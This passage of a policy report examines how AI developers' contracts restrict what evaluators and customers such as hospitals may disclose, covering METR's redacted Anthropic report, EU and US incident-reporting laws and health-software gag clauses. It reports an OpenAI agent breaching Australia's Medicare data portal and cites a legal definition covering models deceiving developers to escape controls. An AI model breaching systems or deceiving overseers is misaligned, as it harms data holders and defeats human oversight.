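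Epoch changed its policy afterwards, promising to tell all contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both to the public without being asked. It continued to work for OpenAI, which commissioned another set of harder problems. The policy still allows Epoch to accept a developer's money and let the developer see the answers, but signing another contract like the first would violate it.

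### What evaluators may publish

Evaluators who work inside a developer's offices have more to reveal than a benchmark's makers, so the right to publish matters more in their contracts. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff have desks and company equipment at Anthropic and can use its internal tools.

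Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the material could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Instead, evaluators would see this material and publish their evidence and conclusions.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) points out that Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings from its reports. This qualifies the claim in Boero (2026), *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, published on the French technology site Clubic, that Anthropic would not be able to silence the evaluators because it has no veto over METR's reports. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

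OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the organisation to delay publication.

Both companies let the evaluator decide whether to publish but keep some control over what evidence appears. They may differ more in the scope of work they allow. A person with access like an employee's can follow up an unexpected remark or document, while an assessor with an agreed scope might have to negotiate first. Delaying publication could be useful if OpenAI needs time to fix a flaw, but the effect depends on whether the assessor can refuse a request to delay and whether the delay has a time limit.

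### The evidence missing from METR's report

METR's work at Anthropic soon showed how much a developer can withhold without a veto. On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Faster progress matters for safety because it leaves less time to test each model and prepare for its risks.

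Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on its study of Anthropic for eleven weeks. It interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

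Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative for that conclusion. According to METR, Anthropic said it did this because the confidential details could help its competitors move faster.

METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended heavily on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

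METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a general index of AI capability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. From the remaining evidence alone, a reader could reasonably conclude that the speed-up was either modest or dramatic.

The redacted evidence may have given METR better reasons to settle on a figure near two, but outsiders cannot check this. METR acknowledged that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Publishing it would have been useful because another expert might have reached a different estimate from the same documents.

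Anthropic's reason for the redactions has some merit. If the report had shown competitors how to speed up their research, it could have increased the risk it was meant to assess. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and a reader cannot tell which deletions served which purpose. METR could protect both interests by sending a regulator a confidential copy, if the access agreement allowed it.

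The subject of a report probably affects how much a developer removes. An account of a model misbehaving may embarrass a developer, but it is less useful to a competitor than a method for doing research faster. Earlier in the year, METR had studied the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' intentions. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions.

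Access to private documents also let METR check Anthropic's public statements. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR read a version of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report with five passages that were missing from the public one. METR tried to show where its conclusions relied on evidence that readers could not see.

The gap between the public and private versions was more significant in Anthropic's next risk report, in August. The public version stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report, and suggested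 that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic left its doubts out of its own public report, which it could do without a contract. The access agreement led to more disclosure in this case, because an outsider who had the private version could tell readers how the two differed. The evaluator's right to announce redactions also helped. Bot Mutiny and Brinsa both mentioned the missing evidence in their headlines, so their readers knew to treat the estimate with care. An evaluator without the right to announce redactions might have had to publish the same conclusion without saying that evidence was missing.

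### The Medicare breach

A long delay in disclosure does not by itself show that a contract caused it. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

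A confidentiality clause could have contributed if the agent was working for a customer whose activities OpenAI had promised to keep secret, but this has not been established. Without such a promise, OpenAI would not normally have needed anyone's permission to report what its own agent had done.

A gap in reporting duties could explain the delay just as well. Data-breach laws usually require the organisation that holds the data to report a breach, but it cannot report one it has not noticed. The agent's developer may find out first, from its own logs, but have no clear duty to tell the organisation whose systems the agent entered. In that situation, neither removing every confidentiality clause nor adding a safety carve-out would guarantee a report, because both permit disclosure without requiring it.

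The delay might also have been mostly a failure to detect the breach. If OpenAI's staff first recognised it in September, they may have reported it quickly, and better monitoring would have helped more than any change to a contract or a law. If they knew in June, the delay needs another explanation. To find it, an investigator would need a record of when the staff first understood what had happened and any contract covering the agent's work.

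## Which laws override the clauses, and where they stop

Most confidentiality clauses make an exception only for disclosures that the law requires, so they can restrict disclosures that reporting laws don't require. A customer with no duty to report must rely on a rule that protects voluntary reports, or on a court refusing to enforce the clause.

### Public policy

Courts in the United States can refuse to enforce a contract term that conflicts with public policy. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of the law that judges often follow, a court does so if legislation makes the term unenforceable, or if a public policy clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing it. One factor is how strongly statutes and earlier decisions support that policy.

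This test favours reports to regulators. A hospital that emailed a health regulator about its triage tool's missed sepsis cases could cite the California decision of 2000, in which the court refused to stop an investor from talking to regulators. The hospital's argument would be much weaker if it gave the developer's internal test report to a newspaper, because it could have gone to the regulator instead.

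Nobody knows the result of a balancing test until a judge applies it. The hospital's lawyer has to predict the result, and the hospital bears the loss if the prediction is wrong. A statute with a clear rule is therefore more useful to a cautious customer than a doctrine that would probably succeed in court.

### Trade-secret exceptions

Section 1833(b) of Title 18 of the U.S. Code protects individuals from liability under federal and state trade-secret law if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also protects disclosures in court documents filed under seal.

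The nurse who noticed the missed cases counts as an individual, but the hospital probably does not, because neighbouring sections set separate penalties for organisations. A tool that misses sepsis does not necessarily break any law. The section also does not protect a warning to another hospital, an incident database or the press.

The immunity covers liability under trade-secret law, but its text does not mention claims for breach of contract. A developer could sue only for breach of the confidentiality clause, and the defendant would again have to rely on public-policy arguments.

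Congress wrote the rule with employees in mind. The law firm Troutman quotes its stated purpose as ensuring that employers and others "cannot bully whistleblowers or other litigants" with trade-secret lawsuits. Winston & Strawn's *Immunity Granted for First Time Under Defend Trade Secrets Act* describes a 2018 case about a dismissed manager who had given company secrets to her lawyer under a court order, a very different situation from a customer reporting a faulty product.

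An employer that leaves notice of the immunity out of its agreements with employees, contractors or consultants can lose the right to extra damages and legal fees when it sues them. A developer has no duty to notify a hospital's staff, who may never learn that the immunity exists.

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 is broader. Under Article 5, a court must reject a trade-secret claim if the defendant disclosed the secret to reveal misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity and acted to protect the general public interest. Organisations can rely on this exception, and it covers public disclosures.

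But an honest design error may be neither misconduct nor wrongdoing. The hospital would have a much better case if it could show that the developer knew about the missed sepsis patients and kept selling the tool without a warning. The exception applies to the remedies in the Directive itself, so a separate claim for breach of contract might survive, as in the United States.

### New York's case against Network Associates

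In July 1999 the online magazine Network World Fusion published a comparison of six firewall products, including Gauntlet, made by Network Associates. The magazine had apparently asked the company for permission to review Gauntlet, and the company had refused. Gauntlet did badly. Network Associates protested, quoting a restriction that it printed on many of its disks and on its download page. The restriction barred customers from publishing reviews without the company's consent, or disclosing benchmark results to anyone without its written approval.

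New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, investigated Network Associates and took it to court over its ban on reviews. In January 2003 the judge ruled against the company because of how it had worded the ban (FindLaw reproduces the opinion in *People v. Network Associates, Inc*). The licence agreement in the box did not contain the ban, and stated that it was the whole agreement between the parties. The text on the disk presented the ban as one of several "rules and regulations". A customer who read both could reasonably conclude that a law or an outside body prohibited reviews.

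Network Associates argued that nobody had shown the wording misled customers or deterred them from publishing. The judge held that the state only had to show that the wording could deceive people. That matters for any clause whose main effect is deterrence, which is hard to prove.

The judge banned the wording and ordered the company to give the attorney general 30 days' notice before it again restricted the publication of tests or reviews. She also required a sworn count of the copies sold with the restriction. The state wanted a penalty of 50 cents per copy, but she left the amount open until she had the count.

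The company's lawyer had written in September 2001 that the company had dropped the restriction, never enforced it and never withheld consent for a review. The claim about consent is hard to reconcile with the magazine's experience. Investigators also found similar language still in use in January 2002. Some of it was on old stock and in downloadable files, but a licence printed in September 2001 also restricted the publication of benchmark results.

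The decision is less useful against AI developers than it may appear. It came from a trial court, and FindLaw's commentary at the time called it novel. It also concerned a ban that was not in the licence, whereas Cohere's benchmarking ban is in the agreement itself, so a customer is unlikely to mistake it for a government rule.

CITP Blog's *Court Throws Out No-Reviews Clause in EULA* describes the attorney general's broader argument that the ban was clearly unenforceable, so including it was essentially a way to trick users into thinking reviews were illegal. If courts accepted that reasoning, it could apply to an openly displayed clause, such as one that appeared to forbid a hospital from ever contacting a regulator.

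### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act creates several duties to disclose. Its most detailed rules are for "high-risk" systems, which include those that sort emergency patients. Under the Act, the "provider" is the company that supplies a system (here, usually the developer), and the "deployer" is the organisation that uses it (usually the customer).

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since 27 July, changed some of these duties and postponed others. The table gives the dates in *Article 113* of the Act. Where it shows two dates, the first applies to systems that the Act lists by use, such as patient triage, and the second applies to systems covered by EU product-safety laws, such as those on medical devices.

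| Article | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | Suppliers give information to companies that build or adapt high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 26 | Customers report serious incidents and certain risks | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 53 | Developers of general-purpose models give documentation to companies that build on them | 2 August 2025 |
| 73 | Developers report serious incidents to authorities | 2 August 2026 |
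| 78 | Regulators protect confidential information | 2 August 2025 |

#### Information from suppliers

Article 25 helps companies that build on another company's AI. If a company turns a general medical chatbot into a triage tool, for example, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and the chatbot's original provider must cooperate with it. Since the 2026 amendments, that cooperation includes "informing the new providers about known limitations and failure modes" where that is relevant to meeting the Act's requirements. It can also include access for testing.

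The original provider can avoid the duty by clearly specifying that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. A standard sentence in a developer's terms might therefore be enough to remove a statutory right to safety information.

Another part of Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on what information, technical access and help the suppliers will give. Most suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. A company negotiating with a large developer could use this rule to ask for failure reports. But the parties write the terms themselves, so a buyer with little bargaining power may get only the minimum.

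Article 53 already applies to developers of general-purpose models. They must give companies that build on a model enough documentation to understand its capabilities and limitations, while protecting trade secrets and confidential business information. The hospital benefits only indirectly because it buys the finished tool, whose maker may have promised to keep the documentation secret.

#### Reports from customers

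Article 26 will do the most to free customers from confidentiality clauses. If a hospital identifies a serious incident, it will have to inform the developer immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it has reason to think that using the tool as instructed creates a risk to health or safety, even if no one has been hurt yet, it will have to stop using the tool and tell the developer or distributor and the authorities.

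Once the duty applies, the hospital's email to the regulator is legally required, so an ordinary compelled-disclosure exception covers it. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the European Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours in draft guidance. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* adds that the customer takes on the developer's reporting duties if the developer has not answered within 24 hours. A developer therefore could not stop a report by ignoring the hospital's messages.

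Until December 2027 at the earliest, though, the hospital has no such duty under the Act. Even then, the Act will not require it to warn other hospitals, so the contract will still determine whether it may tell them what the developer said about the cause.

#### Reports from developers

According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, a developer must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The report is normally due no later than 15 days after the developer or, where applicable, the customer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The developer can send an incomplete report first and the rest later.

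In these urgent cases, a company could not comply with both the Act and a contract that required ten working days' notice before any disclosure mandated by law. The Act would override the contract, but a manager who read only the contract might wait. A contract for EU customers should let any shorter legal deadline override the notice period.

The practical start date for these reports is unclear. Article 73 has applied since August 2026, but the amendments postponed Article 6, which defines high-risk systems. A developer could therefore argue that no system is legally high-risk yet and that it has nothing to report until December 2027. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the start, but it predates the amendments.

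If the triage tool is a medical device, Article 73 requires reports only about breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Harm to a patient from a missed diagnosis would normally be reported under the medical-device rules instead. This avoids duplicate reports, but it may leave an AI regulator with incomplete data on how often AI systems injure patients.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act places a separate duty on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. They must report relevant information about serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The duty binds only the developer, so an outside evaluator that discovers an incident has no matching duty, and its access agreement may forbid it to tell the AI Office voluntarily.

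#### What regulators do with the reports

Article 78 requires regulators to protect the trade secrets and confidential business information they receive. That weakens a developer's argument that any report to a regulator would reveal its secrets to competitors. The article also preserves regulators' power to issue warnings, so a regulator could tell every hospital that a tool misses sepsis without publishing the developer's test report.

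Article 73 requires national authorities to take appropriate measures within seven days of a report and to notify the Commission immediately, but it does not require them to publish the report. Other customers may therefore remain uninformed even if everyone obeys the law.

#### Voluntary reports in the EU

The AI Act also lets any person or organisation complain to an authority about a suspected breach, and it applies the EU's Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches. The Directive protects people who learn of a breach through their work, including a breach by another organisation they deal with. It covers contractors and suppliers' staff as well as employees. They are not liable for breaking a restriction on disclosure if they had reasonable grounds to think the report was necessary to reveal a breach. They cannot give up this protection by contract.

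The nurse would therefore have more protection in the EU than under the US trade-secret rule, as long as she was reporting a breach of the Act. If the tool met every legal requirement and still missed sepsis, the Directive might not help her.

### State laws and federal bills in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law applies to developers that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations.

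The law defines an incident narrowly. The definition covers death or injury resulting from the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or from loss of control over a model. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that materially increases such a risk. Catastrophic means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A triage tool that endangers one patient at a time in many hospitals would not qualify, even if it endangered many patients in total.

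Members of the public may also report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, and a hospital or an outside evaluator could do the same. But SB 53 does not release them from their contracts. Its ban on contract terms that prevent disclosure protects only "covered employees", the developer's own staff who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. METR's evaluators have desks at Anthropic but work for METR, so the ban probably does not cover them.

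The state also keeps the reports out of its public-records system. The Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027. These may show what kinds of incident occur, but a hospital could not use them to identify a model it should stop using.

New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 1 January 2027, requires large developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours. Amendments in 2026 made it similar to SB 53, but it lacks an equivalent ban on terms that silence employees. New York's general labour law protects some workers who report dangers to the public. Neither law gives comparable protection to a customer with a commercial contract.

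By early December 2026, Congress had not enacted any of the main federal bills on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which senators introduced in 2025, shows lawmakers' typical approach. It would protect AI companies' employees and independent contractors who report security vulnerabilities or violations, but not customers such as hospitals. To help customers, a federal law would have to either require their reports or include a safety exception that covers commercial contracts.

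| Law | Who must report | Who is protected if they report voluntarily | Customers and outside testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Developers; customers from December 2027 or August 2028 | People who report a breach they learned of through work | Customers will have a duty; testers have none, but their staff may be protected |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Developers | The same people | No duty; their staff may be protected |
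| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Developers' staff who handle critical risks | May report, but with no protection from their contracts |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Large developers | Nobody under the Act itself | No duty and no protection |
| US trade-secret immunity | Nobody | Individuals who confidentially report suspected lawbreaking | Their staff, but probably not the organisations |
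| EU Trade Secrets Directive | Nobody | Anyone who reveals wrongdoing in the public interest | Covered against trade-secret claims, but perhaps not contract claims |

All four AI rules put the duty to report on the developer, which often has the best evidence. But if a contract stops the developer's staff from reading logs and the hospital has no duty to report, both parties can obey these laws without the regulator learning anything.

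### Whether courts would enforce AI developers' terms

Even where no statute protects a report, the developer may have trouble enforcing its terms. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) argues that many restrictions in AI companies' published terms have a weak legal basis. Henderson and Lemley found no case in which a developer had sought damages or a court order to enforce such terms.

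Henderson and Lemley's argument starts with copyright. A software licence traditionally works because the seller owns the copyright and permits copying on conditions. Under current US policy, however, text that a model generates has no human author, so nobody owns a copyright in it. Henderson and Lemley think the same is probably true of a model's weights, because an automated process sets those billions of numbers. If so, the developer has no copyright to license in either the weights or the text.

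The developer can still claim that the user broke a contract. A user who clicked "I agree" has probably made a contract, while one who never saw the terms may not have. But federal copyright law overrides some state-law claims that would create rights equivalent to copyright. A promise not to copy a model's output could be unenforceable for this reason, since it would give the developer control over material that copyright law leaves free. US appeals courts disagree about how far this rule extends to contracts, so the outcome may depend on where the case is heard.

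Henderson and Lemley think competing-use restrictions are the least likely to survive. A court could refuse to enforce them because they come close to creating a private copyright in a model's output, and because they limit competition. Developers' other legal options look no better. Since a 2021 US Supreme Court decision, for example, breaking a public website's terms of use does not by itself violate the main federal anti-hacking law.

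The copyright argument helps an evaluator accused of building a rival product more than one accused of publishing a test score. A score is a fact about the model and does not copy its output, so the argument applies poorly to benchmarking restrictions. Henderson and Lemley acknowledge that specific terms far removed from copying may survive a copyright challenge. The evaluator would then need a public-policy argument, and no court has settled how strong that would be for an AI safety test.

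The argument is weaker still against a negotiated confidentiality clause. Henderson and Lemley examined published terms of use, which users accept without bargaining. A hospital that signs a contract after its lawyers have reviewed it cannot plausibly claim that it never agreed. Copyright law also generally does not override trade-secret law, which supports promises to keep real secrets. So the clause most likely to stop a hospital from repeating the developer's explanation is also one of the easiest to enforce.

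### How void clauses still deter people

The best measurements of how unenforceable clauses deter people come from research on employment contracts. In *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (2020), Starr, Prescott and Bishara used survey data on about 11,500 US workers to study noncompete clauses, which bar people from joining a rival employer. Workers who had signed one were less likely to move to a competitor, even in states that do not enforce such clauses. Many cited the clause as an important reason for turning down a competitor's offer, and those who expected a lawsuit were more likely to cite it.

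The study compared workers who had signed with those who had not, so other differences between the two groups could explain part of the gap. A hospital also has better legal advice than most employees. But a lawyer who thinks the hospital would probably win may still advise it not to publish, because the case would take two years and cost more than the report is worth to the hospital.

Henderson and Lemley describe similar behaviour around AI. They have seen developers threaten to enforce their terms, and they report that some developers accused researchers of improperly copying a model after the researchers published unwelcome results. They also warn that the terms may discourage good-faith research without stopping people who intend harm. These are two scholars' observations, and they do not show how many tests the threats prevented.

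A void term may still deter people, so Newman and Sawicki recommend that policymakers consider penalties for companies that overuse one-sided terms, particularly several types in combination. A penalty gives the developer a reason to delete the clause, so the customer does not have to find out whether it is void. The 50 cents a copy that New York sought from Network Associates would have worked similarly.

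Penalizing a developer for a clause's wording would not stop it from closing an account without going to court, as Anthropic did to OpenAI. A ruling that the clause is void would not automatically restore the service. Antitrust law sometimes bars companies from setting anti-competitive conditions on access, but such a lawsuit costs far more than most evaluators can afford.

The law would have to prohibit retaliation to deal with the threat of losing access. SB 53 does so only for a developer's covered employees. The EU's Whistleblower Directive counts early cancellation of a contract for goods or services as retaliation, and it also protects organisations connected with the reporter through work. If the nurse reported a breach of the AI Act and the developer cancelled the hospital's contract in response, the hospital could argue that the cancellation was illegal. The hospital could not make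 that argument if the nurse had reported a dangerous flaw that broke no law.

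## What happened when other sectors limited such clauses

US law protects hospitals that report dangerous flaws in certified patient-record software. Hospitals use this software to order drugs, read test results and keep notes. Many developers' contracts once barred customers from describing its faults to outsiders, and Congress acted against those clauses in 2016. This is the closest comparison for AI contracts because the customers are often the same hospitals, the faults can injure patients, and researchers have had several years to look for an effect of the change. US rules on consumer reviews and on reports to the securities regulator are less similar.

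### The evidence against hospital software contracts

Critics called the terms "gag clauses", though they were mostly confidentiality clauses or terms protecting intellectual property. In March 2009 Ross Koppel of the University of Pennsylvania and David Kreda, a software designer, wrote in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that most healthcare software contracts prohibited hospitals from openly disclosing problems, even to other hospitals with the same product. Penn Medicine's summary of the article gives no number of contracts, so their "most" is best read as the judgement of two well-informed critics.

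Koppel and Kreda mainly criticized the hold-harmless clause, which frees the developer from responsibility for errors in its software. Developers argued that clinicians are trained experts who should notice when a computer is wrong. Koppel and Kreda replied that clinicians cannot foresee some errors, citing software that confused kilograms with pounds when calculating doses or wrongly removed warnings about fatal drug allergies. The American Medical Informatics Association later called hold-harmless clauses unethical, according to CAP Today's *Newsbytes* (2011).

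The two kinds of clause reinforce each other. If the hospital has to pay when the software harms a patient, it has its own reason to keep quiet about the fault. The gag clause makes it harder for the hospital to learn that others have had the same problem, and knowing this might have helped its defence.

The Institute of Medicine's *Health IT and Patient Safety* (2012), a report that the US government had requested, described bans on the free exchange of information as "the most critical barrier to patient safety and transparency". But its committee admitted that there was little evidence on the clauses' impact. The committee had not counted how many contracts contained them, and suggested that the health department survey contracts. It cited a personal communication from one person at MaineHealth, a hospital group, for its claim that hospitals might sign without noticing the restrictions.

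The committee had found fewer reports of software-related harm than it expected. The clauses were one possible reason, but the Institute of Medicine also noted that most harmful events in healthcare go unreported, even in hospitals that keep paper records or run strong reporting programmes. Removing the clauses could therefore address only part of the underreporting.

Politico was the first to examine a set of actual contracts. In 2015 it obtained 11 contracts between hospitals and six leading developers, including Epic and Cerner, and found gag clauses in ten of them, according to Healthcare Dive. Developers said the terms protected only their intellectual property. Politico got the contracts through public-records requests, so the sample probably left out private hospitals, and 11 contracts are too few to give a reliable national rate. But they show that the practice extended beyond one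 or two companies.

*Assessing the Status Quo of EHR Accessibility, Usability, and Knowledge Dissemination* reported that many leading developers of electronic health records restricted the publication of screenshots, and that the restrictions themselves were sometimes considered confidential. One hospital's chief medical informatics officer said he or she was not allowed to share the developer's document setting out its limits on publication.

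Congress acted without knowing how common the clauses were. WBUR (2019) reported that there was still no official count three years later, when the regulator was asking the public whether many gag clauses were in use. Nobody knows how common confidentiality clauses are in AI contracts either, but this example suggests that lawmakers don't need to wait for a count if the wording is plainly harmful and banning it has few drawbacks.

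### How the Cures Act rule works

The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 limited the clauses by making it a condition of software certification that developers let people talk about their products. Hospitals rely on certified record software to take part in certain Medicare programmes, so developers have a strong commercial reason to keep their certificates. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, wrote the detailed rule in 2020.

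The text, in eCFR's *§ 170.403 Communications*, first lists six protected subjects:

- how usable the software is
- how well it exchanges data with other systems
- its security
- relevant information about users' experiences
- the developer's business practices in exchanging health data
- how a customer has used the software

If a communication is about one of these subjects, its protection depends on its purpose. Some purposes get full protection, so the developer may not restrict "any information whatsoever", including confidential and proprietary material. Full protection covers disclosures required by law and reports of adverse events, hazards or other unsafe conditions to a government agency, an accreditation body or a patient safety organisation (a group that collects and analyses hospitals' safety reports). It also covers reports to government agencies about cybersecurity threats or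 unlawful practices, and complaints to ONC or a certification body that a developer has broken the certification rules.

This solves the problem with an ordinary "required by law" exception. Suppose the triage tool is part of a certified record system. The hospital could email a health agency about the missed sepsis cases and include the developer's explanation of the cause, even if no law required it to. It could also send the same material to a patient safety organisation, which might match it with reports from other hospitals.

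For communications with any other purpose, including a warning to another hospital or an interview with a journalist, the developer may impose only the restrictions in this table. The examples apply the rule to the triage tool.

| What the developer may restrict | Limits on the restriction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What its own employees and contractors say | A hospital that develops its own software may not silence staff who use it | The developer may stop its engineer from speaking to the press, but not the hospital's nurse |
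| Details of parts that users do not see | The rule sets no further limit | How the model weighs each symptom |
| Use or disclosure of its intellectual property | No broader than necessary, and it must allow fair use of copyrighted work | Republishing the whole technical manual |
| Screenshots and video | The developer may forbid alterations, except notes and resizing, and more images than the point requires | One screen showing a sepsis patient ranked as routine is allowed |
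| Information learned only in testing before release | Once the product is on sale, people may discuss the six subjects, within the other limits | A fault that the hospital saw only during an early trial |

The hospital could therefore tell another hospital that the tool had ranked several sepsis patients as routine. The developer might still be able to stop the first hospital from explaining why, if the explanation described the model's internal workings. The same limit would apply to a report to a public incident database not run by a government agency, accreditation body or patient safety organisation.

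The rule also barred developers from signing, renewing or enforcing a contract that broke it. If a contract in force on 30 June 2020 contained a banned term, the developer had to remove or void the term when the parties next renewed or changed the contract. Until then, starting in 2021, the developer had to tell affected customers in writing every year that it would not enforce the term. ONC's *Certification Companion Guide* (2020) records that the agency extended some compliance dates because of the pandemic.

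The annual letter is sensible because void clauses can still deter people. If the developer has promised not to enforce a clause, a hospital does not have to ask a lawyer whether a court would. But the letter helps less if it is vague. In its *Communication Condition of Certification Notice*, the medical software developer ModMed promises not to enforce any contract language that restricts protected communications, but it refers customers to the federal rule for the details, so a busy doctor would still have to work out which communications are protected.

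The rule does not limit hold-harmless clauses. A hospital may now be free to report a software fault, but if it has accepted all liability for the software, its lawyers may still advise against reporting. The Institute of Medicine had warned that clauses shifting liability to users discourage them from sharing information.

### Whether the rule reaches AI

The rule makes no exception for AI, so it should cover a sepsis alert or triage tool that a developer supplies as part of certified software. It does not cover a separate AI product from a company with no certified software. In a fact sheet, ONC (2022) describes the protected communications as those about certified products.

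The rule is harder to apply when record software contains another company's model. The hospital could still report what it saw. But the rule binds the record company, which holds the certificate, and that company might have promised the model's developer to keep test results secret. The rule would not clearly override a restriction imposed by a developer outside the certification programme. It also lets the record company protect other companies' intellectual property in its software.

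As of eCFR's August 2026 update, the text had not changed since November 2020. On 26 October ONC finalised a broad deregulatory rule called HTI-5, which takes effect 60 days after its publication on 28 October. The contents list in ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) names five certification conditions that the rule addresses, which do not include the condition on communications. Landi (2026) reports in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* that ONC scaled back its original proposal and postponed changes to its separate rules against blocking the exchange of health information.

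HTI-5 reduces what hospitals are entitled to know about AI. From January 2025, developers of certified software had to give users 31 pieces of information about each predictive tool they supplied. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these included who had built and funded the tool, what data it was trained on, its known risks, and how well it performed. Developers also had to apply risk-management practices to the tools. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that ONC called the information requirements an "AI model card" and proposed to drop both these and the risk-management requirements. Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026) reports that the final rule removes the model cards.

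The hospital will therefore keep its right to speak about the triage tool, but it may have less information to share. Without the developer's performance figures, staff may struggle to tell whether three missed sepsis cases are within the expected error rate or mean that something has gone wrong. A hospital can still ask for those figures in its contract, but a small one may not get them.

### Whether hospitals shared more afterwards

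The best before-and-after evidence concerns screenshots, which can show a design fault much more clearly than a written description can. Developers had often restricted them. Bapna, Miller and Ratwani (2023), in *Electronic health record “gag clauses” and the prevalence of screenshots*, searched a medical database for US articles on the usability and safety of record software. Two of the researchers independently checked each article for screenshots and judged whether those without any would have benefited from one.

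| | 2015–2019 | 2020–April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant articles | 79 | 40 |
| Contained a screenshot | 6 (7.6%) | 3 (7.5%) |
| Had none but would have benefited | 8 (10.1%) | 8 (20%) |

Bapna and colleagues concluded that the rule had little impact on the use of screenshots. The data fit that conclusion, but the sample is too small to rule out a substantial improvement. If the true share of articles with screenshots had doubled to 15%, a sample of 40 would still contain three or fewer such articles about 13% of the time. The apparent doubling in articles that lacked a useful screenshot could also be due to chance.

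The study's timing also makes an effect harder to find. It counts all of 2020 as after the change, although it dates the restriction from 30 June. The researchers acknowledge that authors may have written some of the later articles while the old clauses still applied. They also point out that authors under gag clauses may never have considered using a screenshot, or may have written in a way that did not call for one.

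The researchers suggest that authors and publishers may not understand the rule, or may fear retaliation from a developer that the hospital relies on for repairs and upgrades. Both explanations are plausible, but the study reviewed articles without interviewing their authors. The American Medical Association's *Can physicians openly discuss EHR issues?* (2025) treats the findings as a sign of continuing hesitancy and calls on hospital leaders, developers and journal editors to publicise the rule.

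Screenshots in journals are also a narrow measure. A medical database would not include a nurse's report to a patient safety organisation or a phone call between two hospitals. Such disclosures are the most likely to prevent further injuries, but no published count compares them before and after the rule. Developers have had to change their contracts, and at least some have told customers about it, but the effect on patient safety is unknown.

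The rule's wording is a useful model for AI contracts, but the evidence for its results is weaker. Its full protection for voluntary safety reports and its annual notice would transfer almost word for word. Certification would be much harder to copy, because hospitals buy certified record software partly to meet the requirements of Medicare programmes, whereas a company buying a general-purpose chatbot may not care whether it is certified. The exception for parts that users do not see would also leave a larger gap in AI. Many dangerous faults in record software, such as a misleading menu, are visible on the screen. With a triage model, the screen may show only a wrong ranking, and the evidence that explains it may be in test results and update records that the developer can keep secret.

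### The Consumer Review Fairness Act

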